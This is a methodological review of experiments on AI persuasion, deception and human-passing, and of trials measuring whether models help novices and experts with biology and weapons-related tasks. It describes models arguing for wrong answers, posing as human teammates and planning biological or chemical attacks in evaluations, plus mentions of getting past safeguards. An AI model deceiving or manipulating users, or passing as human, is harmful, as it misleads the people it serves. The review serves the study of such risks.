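For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans on Prolific for a quiz of ten two-choice questions. 180 participants took the quiz alone, 354 took it while chatting with another participant, and 354 took it while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 354 were the human persuaders, who competed for bonuses. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

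People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude did. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer Claude argued for 45.7 percent of the time, but Claude didn't cause all of these errors, since people working alone got about 30 percent wrong. In a second study, with 559 people and a partly different set of questions, DeepSeek v3 cut accuracy by 17.5 percentage points.

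When Claude argued for a wrong answer, participants' compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. The average and the trend imply that Claude's false advice succeeded about 53 percent of the time on the first question and 39 percent on the tenth, while human persuaders' success rate stayed near 35 percent. A one-question experiment would therefore have found a much larger advantage for Claude than a ten-question one. Compliance with Claude's truthful advice did not decline significantly, so boredom is unlikely to fully explain the drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude's advice after catching it in an error.

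If people can learn to distrust a chatbot over ten questions, they might also learn to from previous studies. Someone who took part in a similar experiment last month may start out as distrustful as a newcomer is by the end. Researchers can at least exclude people who took part in their own earlier deception studies, and ask the rest whether they have done anything similar.

Quiz takers were also more likely to say their partner was an AI when it was Claude (about 91 percent) than when it was a human (51 percent). If people follow advice less when they think it comes from an AI, the comparison understates Claude's advantage. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between people who thought their human partner was an AI and people who didn't, but warn that the test was weak. With about 160 people in each group and the spread of scores in the paper, it could reliably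 detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Because the shares who said their partner was an AI differed by 40 percentage points, a 6-point effect would change Claude's overall advantage of 7.6 points by about 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points, which wouldn't overturn the main result.

The comparison is also valid only if the human persuaders wrote their own arguments. They averaged 14 words per question while Claude averaged 70, so probably few of them pasted in arguments from a chatbot.

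### Students and Prolific members as judges

In a Turing test, an AI tries to pass as human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the same test on 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then decided which was the person. Judges knew that exactly one of the two was an AI, so even a judge who distrusted everyone had to choose, and general suspicion couldn't push the result up or down.

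The person in each test came from the same pool as the judge. Some models were prompted to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise a weak system.

| AI system | Judged human by students | Judged human by Prolific members |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
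| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

All six systems did better against Prolific members than against students. Across all 1,023 games, students picked the AI 39 percent of the time, while Prolific members picked it 53 percent of the time.

Inattention on Prolific can't be the only reason for the gap. Judges who guess at random pull every result towards 50 percent, which would fit the last four rows. But Llama with a persona scored below 50 percent with students and well above it with Prolific members, who must have found something about it more convincing than the real person. Prolific members asked more about emotions and taboo subjects, while students asked more logic and maths questions. But students were more accurate with nearly every type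 of question, so the choice of questions doesn't explain much of the gap. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy.

The human witnesses may be part of the explanation. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, students may have shared more common ground, such as details of campus life, which helped them question each other. The models had some of this information, including the current psychology courses. Having students judge Prolific members, and Prolific members judge students, would show how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from the witnesses.

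Some of the conclusions depended on the participant pool. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 percent. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and Llama, both without a persona, failed with students and passed on Prolific. The standard is also easier to meet in a small sample. GPT-4.5 without a persona played only 76 games on Prolific, too few to distinguish its rate of 42 percent from 50 percent.

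A later version with 15-minute conversations recruited 205 new participants, all from Prolific. Dolan reports that when the models were given a persona, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and Llama 56 percent. The Prolific participants couldn't reliably spot the AI even with more time, but students might have used the extra time better.

### Differences between countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is a rare manipulation study with participants in several countries (the UK, the US and India). It tests manipulation on health, finance and public policy. The AI was most effective on finance and least effective on health.

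The health result may be partly due to the comparison condition, in which participants read flip cards instead of talking with an AI. The cards worked unusually well for health, possibly because the researchers introduced them as reviews from focus groups, whereas they introduced them as analysts' views for finance and as search results for policy. A more convincing cover story for the cards makes the AI look less manipulative by comparison.

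The ranking of countries depended on the outcome measured. On public policy, Americans were more likely than British participants to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or to commit money, even though their beliefs strengthened less. A company might therefore conclude that its model posed more or less risk in India depending on whether it measured only commitments or only beliefs. Cash commitments are also hard to compare between countries, because the same sum can mean much more to participants in one than in another. If each country's sample comes from a different panel, differences between the panels may also explain some of the difference between countries.

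### What researchers say about a partner

Researchers who want to hide an AI among people can tell participants something false, something vague, or something true that still leaves them uncertain. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) told 212 people from Prolific that they would work with two other "students" recruited online. The researchers formed 92 groups of three, and in 64 of these the third member was GPT-5. Each group had ten minutes to rank twelve items by usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness. The AI made occasional typos, varied the timing of its messages and never mentioned being an AI. The researchers debriefed everyone afterwards.

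Only about 28 percent of participants identified the AI, though Yan and colleagues counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, so some of the other 72 percent may have been unsure rather than fooled. In the quiz and the bidding game, the figure was about 90 percent. The tasks and models differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that the quiz takers and many of the bidders knew in advance that they might meet an AI. Warning people about AI probably makes them recognize more chatbots but also mistake more humans for AI.

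Dropout is also a problem in groups like these. Yan and colleagues excluded groups with incomplete sessions. If each person has a 5 percent chance of leaving early, 14 percent of groups with three humans will be incomplete, but only 10 percent of groups with two humans and an AI. The remaining groups may differ in how patient their members are, even though everyone was equally likely to leave.

Ferraz and Houf told participants nothing false. Their 1,395 participants played 30 rounds in which two players bid for a prize of 100 points and both had to pay their bids. The opponent was a person, an AI trained to imitate people or an AI trained to play optimally. Some participants knew which type they faced, some knew it was one of two types with equal probability, and some knew only that they had "an opponent". Because the same type of opponent appeared under several true descriptions, the researchers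 could separate the effect of the description from the effect of the opponent's play.

Telling participants that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical closing price by 6.7 points. Telling them that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points, while the plain description "an AI" had no detectable effect. The number of studies participants had previously completed on Prolific didn't detectably change these effects, but this is weak evidence about people who have never taken part in a study. Each description was used in separate sessions over about six weeks, so differences between the sessions could account for part of the result.

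The descriptions changed behaviour even though many participants ended up not believing them. Among people who faced a human, the published counts imply that 74 percent of those given a vaguer description guessed "AI", compared with 61 percent of those told the plain truth. Participants earned 15 pence for a correct guess, so they had a reason to answer honestly. But they guessed only after the last round, and may have believed the description while bidding.

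The human opponents in a study like this must actually be human, because an AI agent responding in their place would make an otherwise true description false. Ferraz and Houf used a CAPTCHA and hidden trap questions, and excluded one participant for automated responding. These checks are a minimum, as are the audits of suppliers.

### Low stakes and payment for accuracy

The sums at stake in these experiments are small. In the bidding game, the 100-point prize was worth 20 pence, so the two descriptions changed the typical price by between 1 and 2 pence a round. Participants who finished with a negative balance got no bonus, so someone far behind could bid recklessly without losing any more money. People bidding with their own savings might respond less to a description or take it much more seriously.

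Quiz takers in the deception study by Liu and colleagues received £5, and the 50 most accurate of the 708 who had a partner won another £10. The bonus gave them some reason to resist bad advice. Without it, more of them might have clicked whatever their partner suggested to finish sooner, which would look like successful deception. But a one in 14 chance of £10 is a weak incentive compared with what people stand to lose in a decision about a pension. Changing one's mind about a trivia question also has no social consequences, so people may give way more easily than they would on religion or politics.

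Paying for accuracy also tempts people to look up the answers, which would hide the effect of the deception. The researchers banned search engines and AI tools, and included forecasts about the following two weeks, which nobody could look up. Claude's false advice lowered accuracy by 15 points across all questions and by about 19 points excluding the forecasts. Widespread cheating should have made the drop smaller on the questions people could look up, although the forecasts also differed in other ways, such as giving the persuaders less information.

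The ban makes the result harder to apply to ordinary life, where a quick search is one of the best defences against a false claim. Quiz takers with a partner also had to spend at least two minutes on each question. The 15-point drop is therefore the effect on people who couldn't cut the conversation short or check what they were told. Letting a random half of participants use a search engine would show how much of the drop remains when people can check, and how many of them do.

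## Uplift trials with novices

Unlike most persuasion and deception experiments, uplift trials with novices need people who know little about a field but will spend hours, days or weeks working in it. Four recent trials recruited such people to test whether AI helps them with biology or with planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people from around Boston took part in the summer of 2025. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which used low-risk materials and together represent the work of making a virus from a known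 genetic sequence.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 participants on work done entirely on a computer. They answered difficult biology questions or wrote code, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

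*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran on a model before its release. In the test, 527 people wrote attack plans, which experts graded and nobody carried out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest trial, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in which researchers asked 10 employees to attempt a standard three-day procedure with bacteria.

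| Trial | Participants | Most experience allowed | How researchers kept AI from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153, mostly students | Two weeks of relevant laboratory work | Blocked it on devices and on the network |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57, including company staff | "Little to no" experience of complex biological experiments | Banned it and logged use of the study's own AI platform |
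| Gupta and colleagues | 527, recruited largely through universities | Usually an unfinished degree in the field | Provided a search engine instead |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees | No laboratory work in biology | Allowed only internet sources and watched people work |

### Who counted as a novice

Under these definitions, a computer science student who had never studied biology could have joined the Boston trial but not Amazon's biological group, which required a college-level course in the life sciences. A third-year biology student who had spent a summer cloning DNA could have joined Amazon's trial but had too much laboratory experience for the Boston trial.

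Hong and colleagues limited how much practical experience participants could have, but not how much biology they could know. Most participants (84 percent) scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. But 81 percent were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of them must have known more biology than the average adult.

Gupta and colleagues set minimum and maximum levels of prior study for participants. For chemical and biological scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in the field and could be partway through a degree in it, but could not have finished one. For radiological scenarios, they needed a course that covered radiation and could be partway through a physics degree. For nuclear scenarios, there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses in nuclear science.

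The floor is there because complete beginners supposedly couldn't act on a model's guidance and would face too many other obstacles. That may be true, but the trial can't test it, because it excluded beginners from most of the scenarios. The ceiling is there because people with more training might be able to plan an attack without AI. Gupta and colleagues say including them would inflate the measured effect, which seems backwards. Training would raise scores in both groups, and if trained people needed AI less, the gap between the groups would shrink. The ceiling still makes sense, because the company wants to know whom the model newly enables.

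Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. They describe 10 participants as non-STEM. Most of the 10 had studied subjects such as English, film or communications, but one was a computer science student and another was a master's student in psychology with a focus on neuroscience. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Some people in both groups had experience evaluating or prompting language models, so they were novices in biology but not in AI.

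### How the researchers found and assigned people

For the Boston trial, Hong and colleagues advertised at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be available for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the procedure. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

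Amazon's trial started with a much larger pool of over 7,000 people, whom the team invited through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their studies and their experience with AI. After manual vetting and the planning sessions, 527 remained, or about one in 13 of those invited.

Gupta and colleagues call this study a randomised controlled trial in a table that compares it with earlier work, but they don't describe a random procedure. They say only that they tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. Random assignment within each level of experience would do that, but so would a coordinator assigning people by hand. The method matters because one group had to attend on two days and the others on only one. If people with more free time ended up in the two-day group, they may also have been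 more committed to the task.

The published group sizes don't add up to 527 either. They total 531: 137 for chemical scenarios, 139 for biological, 120 for radiological and 135 for nuclear. The paper doesn't explain the extra four. Four people might have taken part in two fields each, or the team might have discarded four plans after making the table. The discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion.

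The groups were more unbalanced in the radiological field, where the group with AI from the start had 35 people and the other two had 43 and 42. Groups in the other fields had 44 to 49. The team may not have found enough people who had taken a course covering radiation, or more people may have dropped out of the group with AI from the start. This was also the only field in which the model passed Amazon's threshold for a material effect, so a count of dropouts by group would have been useful.

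Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without AI. The 10 non-STEM participants instead alternated between the two on successive tasks, so they could predict which condition was coming next. What they learned from AI on one task might also have helped them on the next task, when they worked without it, which would make the measured effect too small.

### Keeping AI away from the control group

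Participants in Boston worked on laptops and phones that the trial provided. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The two groups worked in separate rooms. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the trial blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend.

The firewalls didn't cover participants' own devices at home. The rules banned homework on the tasks and banned the control group from getting help from AI, but people spent only 20 hours a week in the laboratory. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used AI, two had used it once, two had used it in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven didn't answer. If all seven had used it, 11 of the 76 controls, or 14 percent, would have been contaminated. By the contamination formula, that would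 shrink a true effect by at most 14 percent, provided that occasional use at home helped no more than full access in the laboratory.

Self-reports probably miss some AI use. Some people may have taken the question about AI use "during the study" to mean only during sessions, and many crowdworkers who used chatbots against the rules didn't admit it. Even so, unreported use would have to be very common to hide a large benefit from AI.

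Controls in the Scale AI trial faced weaker barriers to using AI. Zhang and colleagues told them to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study's platform recorded every request to the models it hosted, but it couldn't detect someone opening a chatbot elsewhere. The researchers argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This is plausible, but it doesn't cover the programmers. If controls did cheat, AI probably helped even more than the results suggest.

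Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine. They don't say whether it showed AI summaries or whether anything stopped people from opening a chatbot. Each facilitator looked after 5 to 15 participants, so a chatbot in another tab could easily have gone unnoticed.

At Los Alamos, observers watched everyone, and an expert advised participants who got stuck so that they could complete as much of the procedure as possible. This was a problem because a control participant who gets a hint from a biologist has received much the same kind of help as the AI is supposed to provide. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without it, so the groups differed by only one person on both measures.

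### Why the Boston trial couldn't detect a modest effect

In the Boston trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher rates, based on simulations from a pilot. The table compares their assumptions with the results, using the rates Active Site reports for single tasks.

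| Task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The assumed success rate for controls was about right for cell culture but much too high for the other two tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting that 27 percent of people with AI and 12 percent without it would complete all three tasks.

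The planned sample of 150 gave a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the control group to 7 points in favour of the AI group, so the advantage of nearly 22 points that the trial was designed to detect is still very unlikely under these conditions.

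Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got in each task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but these results overlap, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task is also counted at the first four. A model based on each person's furthest step gave an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task. That is decent evidence that AI helped people make progress, but much weaker evidence that it would have helped them finish.

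### Counting only the people who kept coming

Cell culture, keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations, showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. Fifty-three of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it, a difference of 13.6 percentage points. The P value, the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

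Hong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the control group, including two from each group who had succeeded. Among those who remained, 51 of 64 in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the control group had succeeded. The difference rose to 17.2 percentage points and P fell to 0.025.

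The second analysis is less trustworthy than the first because it excludes people for something they did after assignment. Trimming bounds that assume nothing about who would have stayed put the effect between −3 and +45 points for people who would have attended regularly whichever group they were assigned to. This range does not account for sampling error.

Both P values also come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues planned the one-sided test in advance, but they also tested several tasks without adjusting for the added risk of false positives. The cell-culture finding is a reason to run another trial, but I wouldn't put much weight on whether P falls above or below 0.05.

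### A large effect on written questions

Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger effect. Accuracy was about 5 percent among controls and just over 17 percent among novices with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper says novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure compares the two groups' odds of being right, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

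The 10 non-STEM participants worked through about 200 questions in all, from six of the eight sets of tasks. Despite the number of questions, 10 people is a small sample, so the result may not hold for a different group, especially one that had never worked with language models.

AI greatly raised scores on computer-based tasks but had no clear effect on completion in a laboratory, though both trials used models from around mid-2025. The participants differed, but the difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Participants can submit a model's answer to a written question, but in a laboratory they have to carry out its advice by hand, and the advice has to be right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe an analysis of the Boston transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of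 practical skill was not the only thing holding participants back.

### Students and staff as stand-ins for attackers

Researchers can't recruit people who would use biology or chemistry to cause harm, so they have to judge how closely the students and employees they do recruit resemble such people.

One difference is that an attacker could continue for years. Participants in Boston attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, but their trial ended after eight weeks. A longer trial could measure a larger or smaller effect. Suppose AI raises a novice's weekly chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. After eight weeks, 34 percent of people without AI and 57 percent with it have succeeded, a gap of 23 points. After a year, nearly everyone in both groups has succeeded and the gap is under 7 points. If AI raises the weekly chance from 0.5 to 1 percent, the gap is 4 points after eight weeks and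 18 after a year. A short trial can therefore understate what AI adds for a patient attacker on a very hard task and overstate it on an easier one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size based on the attacker's persistence. For an attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, they would put about 100 people in the treatment group. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average before giving up, so the rule treats 100 people who each try once like one person who tries 100 times. But one person learns from each failure, and 100 separate beginners don't have that advantage. A group of 100 is also small for detecting rare successes. If each person has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody in the group does, and it takes about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

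Skill with AI is another difference. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so the training couldn't favour one group. Some people in the AI group hardly used the models, while others used them heavily. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a mistake. Heavier users weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. In the Scale AI trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

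Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Boston trial, writes in a post for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well. A determined attacker could practise for months first. But many dangerous people may be less skilled with chatbots than a student in Boston.

The volunteers were also unusual in other ways. In Boston, 127 participants took an abstract reasoning test at the end of the trial and averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. That puts a typical participant in roughly the top sixth of the population. Higher scorers were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so average adults would probably do worse than these volunteers, with or without AI. The trial found no sign that AI helped high scorers more than low scorers, but it could have missed a moderate difference. Employees of a national laboratory are probably even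 less typical, since they are used to technical work and strict procedures.

Pay is a poor substitute for an attacker's motive. Active Site's trial paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol, and Scale AI's paid $28 an hour for written tasks and $50 for coding. These payments reward people for taking part. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that researchers could use pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but that this might attract people who care mainly about the money. Gupta and colleagues used role play instead, giving each participant about a page on an invented attacker's life, beliefs and motives. This may have made the plans more realistic, but it can't make a student care about the outcome as an attacker would. Researchers could test how much motivation matters by offering a random half of each group a large bonus for success and checking whether the effect of AI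 changes.

Students seem to be reasonable stand-ins for a capable amateur with a few months to spare, but studying them reveals little about someone who would work for years or a group that includes a trained scientist. Righetti notes that the Boston trial directly tested only whether AI let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and that trials with teams of experts would be harder to set up.

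### Reasons the estimates could be too low

The models in the Boston trial are now old. Righetti reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same work. Users are also gaining experience, and other companies can build tools that make a model easier to use in a laboratory.

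The tasks may also have been too hard to show a benefit within eight weeks. About 94 percent of people in both groups failed, so AI could have helped many of them get close without changing the main result. Giving both groups the same crucial source can also hide a benefit. In one task from the Scale AI trial, everyone received the scientific paper that described the method, and the control group did slightly better than the group with AI (58 percent compared with 53). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper spared participants a literature search that AI might have made easier.

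### Reasons the estimates could be too high

Participants in Boston used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. People using the public versions might have received less help. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, but some of their participants had experience testing models. The percentage probably counts some people more than once, because the figures in the same table match fractions of 77 and the whole study had 57 participants.

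The Boston trial also supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. Outside a trial, someone who can't set up a laboratory gets no benefit from better advice on lab work. AI's practical effect could therefore be smaller than the measured one, unless AI also helps people overcome such obstacles.

Participants knew whether they had AI, so the control group may have tried less hard. There is little sign of this in the Boston trial, where the two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. The risk seems greater in the Scale AI trial, where participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer and could stop a task once they felt they were making no progress. Some of them worked at a company that evaluates AI models and may have expected the models to do well.

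One comparison in Amazon's trial mixes the effect of AI with the effect of extra time. One group wrote plans for six hours without AI, then came back on another day to improve them for four hours with it. No group came back to revise its plans without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the plan. Amazon would call the model's effect material only if the model also passed a separate comparison between people who did and didn't have AI on the first day, which limits this problem. In the radiological field, the model passed both comparisons. Amazon then changed the model and its content filters before wider release, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer passed the threshold when they tested it again.

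Even an accurate estimate of uplift doesn't measure the total risk, because novices can also succeed without AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on laboratory inexperience to prevent misuse. The Boston control group gives this view some support, since 55 percent of its members learned to culture human cells within eight weeks using only the internet.

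## Uplift trials with experts and working professionals

Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. People with skills that could be misused also need less help to cause serious harm. But trials with scientists have been much smaller than the novice trials in Boston and at Amazon, partly because scientists are harder to recruit.

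Recruiting professionals is difficult partly because their time is expensive. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher studying AI in legal work who recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A trial needs about 63 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If each person works 16 hours at $150 an hour, the fees alone for two groups come to about $300,000.

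In a narrow field, there may not be 126 suitable people willing to take part at any price. Many specialists will know each other, so participants may discuss the task and graders may recognise a colleague's work. The team also has to check credentials, because impostors can outnumber real specialists among applicants for a well-paid study. If the task is sensitive, the team may not be able to describe it until people have signed a confidentiality agreement, which will deter some of them. Secrecy can continue after the trial. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for commercial or security reasons.

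### Who counts as an expert

Researchers define "expert" differently from trial to trial. In 2024, OpenAI called biologists with PhDs experts. In June 2026, Anthropic described an exercise with PhD chemists as "non-expert", apparently because they didn't specialise in chemical weapons or in defence against them. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader who relies on them to compare the two companies' results may equate groups with different expertise or treat similar groups as different.

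In Amazon's trial, novices wrote attack plans and experts graded them. Gupta and colleagues required technical graders to have a PhD in the relevant field or be close to finishing one, to have worked specifically on the type of weapon involved, or to have spent decades in technical roles at a nuclear reactor. Graders of the operational side, such as avoiding the police, needed similar academic credentials in terrorism or organised crime, substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject, or significant experience, typically ten years or more, in the military, intelligence or law enforcement.

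These criteria are fairly easy to check from a CV, a publication list and a reference, but they are less reliable evidence that someone can do a particular task. A PhD student ranked as "near expert", one level below expert, on the trial's own scale for the quality of a model's instructions, so some of its expert graders may have been near experts by that standard.

### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI ran a well-known early trial with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students who had studied some biology. Participants answered questions about the steps involved in creating a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of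 these differences was statistically significant.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.88 points. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting that gain with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 81 experts per group, and an even split of the 50 experts gives 25. The result was therefore compatible with both no benefit and a fairly large one. It is also mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

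This study had a control group, and OpenAI assigned people to the groups at random. Gupta and colleagues mistakenly cite it as an example of work without control groups or randomisation.

### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, which are released with a model and report on its abilities and risks. The three cards below describe several exercises with scientists.

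| Exercise | System card | People with the model | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a laboratory protocol for a virus | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 biologists | 6 |
| Planning a biological catastrophe | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 biologists | None reported |
| Planning a biological catastrophe, in teams | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 teams of three | None reported |
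| Designing a new chemical agent | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 7 chemists | 3 |
| Protecting crops from an engineered disease | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 6 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None reported |
| Protecting crops from an engineered disease | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 5 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None reported |

In the virus trial, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who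 had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

A trial with groups of 12 and 6 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The significant result is therefore evidence of a substantial benefit, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. Comparisons between models are even less certain. An earlier group of ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours and the later groups had three, so the difference may be due to the extra day or to chance.

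The card doesn't describe how Anthropic assigned people to groups. Random assignment is especially important with so few people, though it can't guarantee balance. If half of 18 participants are skilled with AI and the researchers draw six at random for the control group, there is about a one in eight chance that at least five of the six will be skilled or at least five will be unskilled.

Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols written by biologists using the same model. On this task, the biologists' training seems to have added little to the model's work. A written protocol may be a poor test of what experts contribute, since much of their skill is in noticing when an experiment is going wrong.

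The chemistry trial was even smaller. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" for the seven chemists who had Mythos 5 over the three who had only the internet. One unusually good or bad chemist can greatly change the average of a three-person control group.

### Specialists, generalists and panels

In the crop exercise, Anthropic tested whether AI lets a general biologist match a specialist. Of the six biologists in June, three were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might help create new weapons.

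If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it. In September, Anthropic ran two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists scored marginally higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The two exercises suggest that generalists with AI can do work in the same range as specialists with AI, but eleven teams are too few to show much more.

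Each biologist worked with an expert in using language models, so the exercise measured what a pair with two rare skills could do. This is sensible for estimating what a well-organised group could do, but a lone biologist might get much less from the same model.

Anthropic also asks panels of specialists to work with a model and rate how much it helps, from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). These ratings are expert judgements rather than trial results, because there is no comparison group working without the model. They can also depend heavily on who is on the panel. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, meaning it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The median was 3, but it would have been 0 if either of the first two had also given a 0.

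The experts also rated the scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, but people are poor judges of their own plans. One expert who tested Mythos Preview warned that a model can seem most helpful outside one's own field partly because errors are harder to recognise there. Independent graders are more reliable, and in the April exercise with ten biologists they found technical gaps in even the best plans.

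### Where companies find these experts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, which supply skilled contractors to AI companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

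Such firms have already collected CVs and can find people quickly. But many of their contractors earn money by writing or checking material for language models, so they probably use AI more skilfully than most people with the same degree. That could make the measured uplift larger than it would be for a typical scientist.

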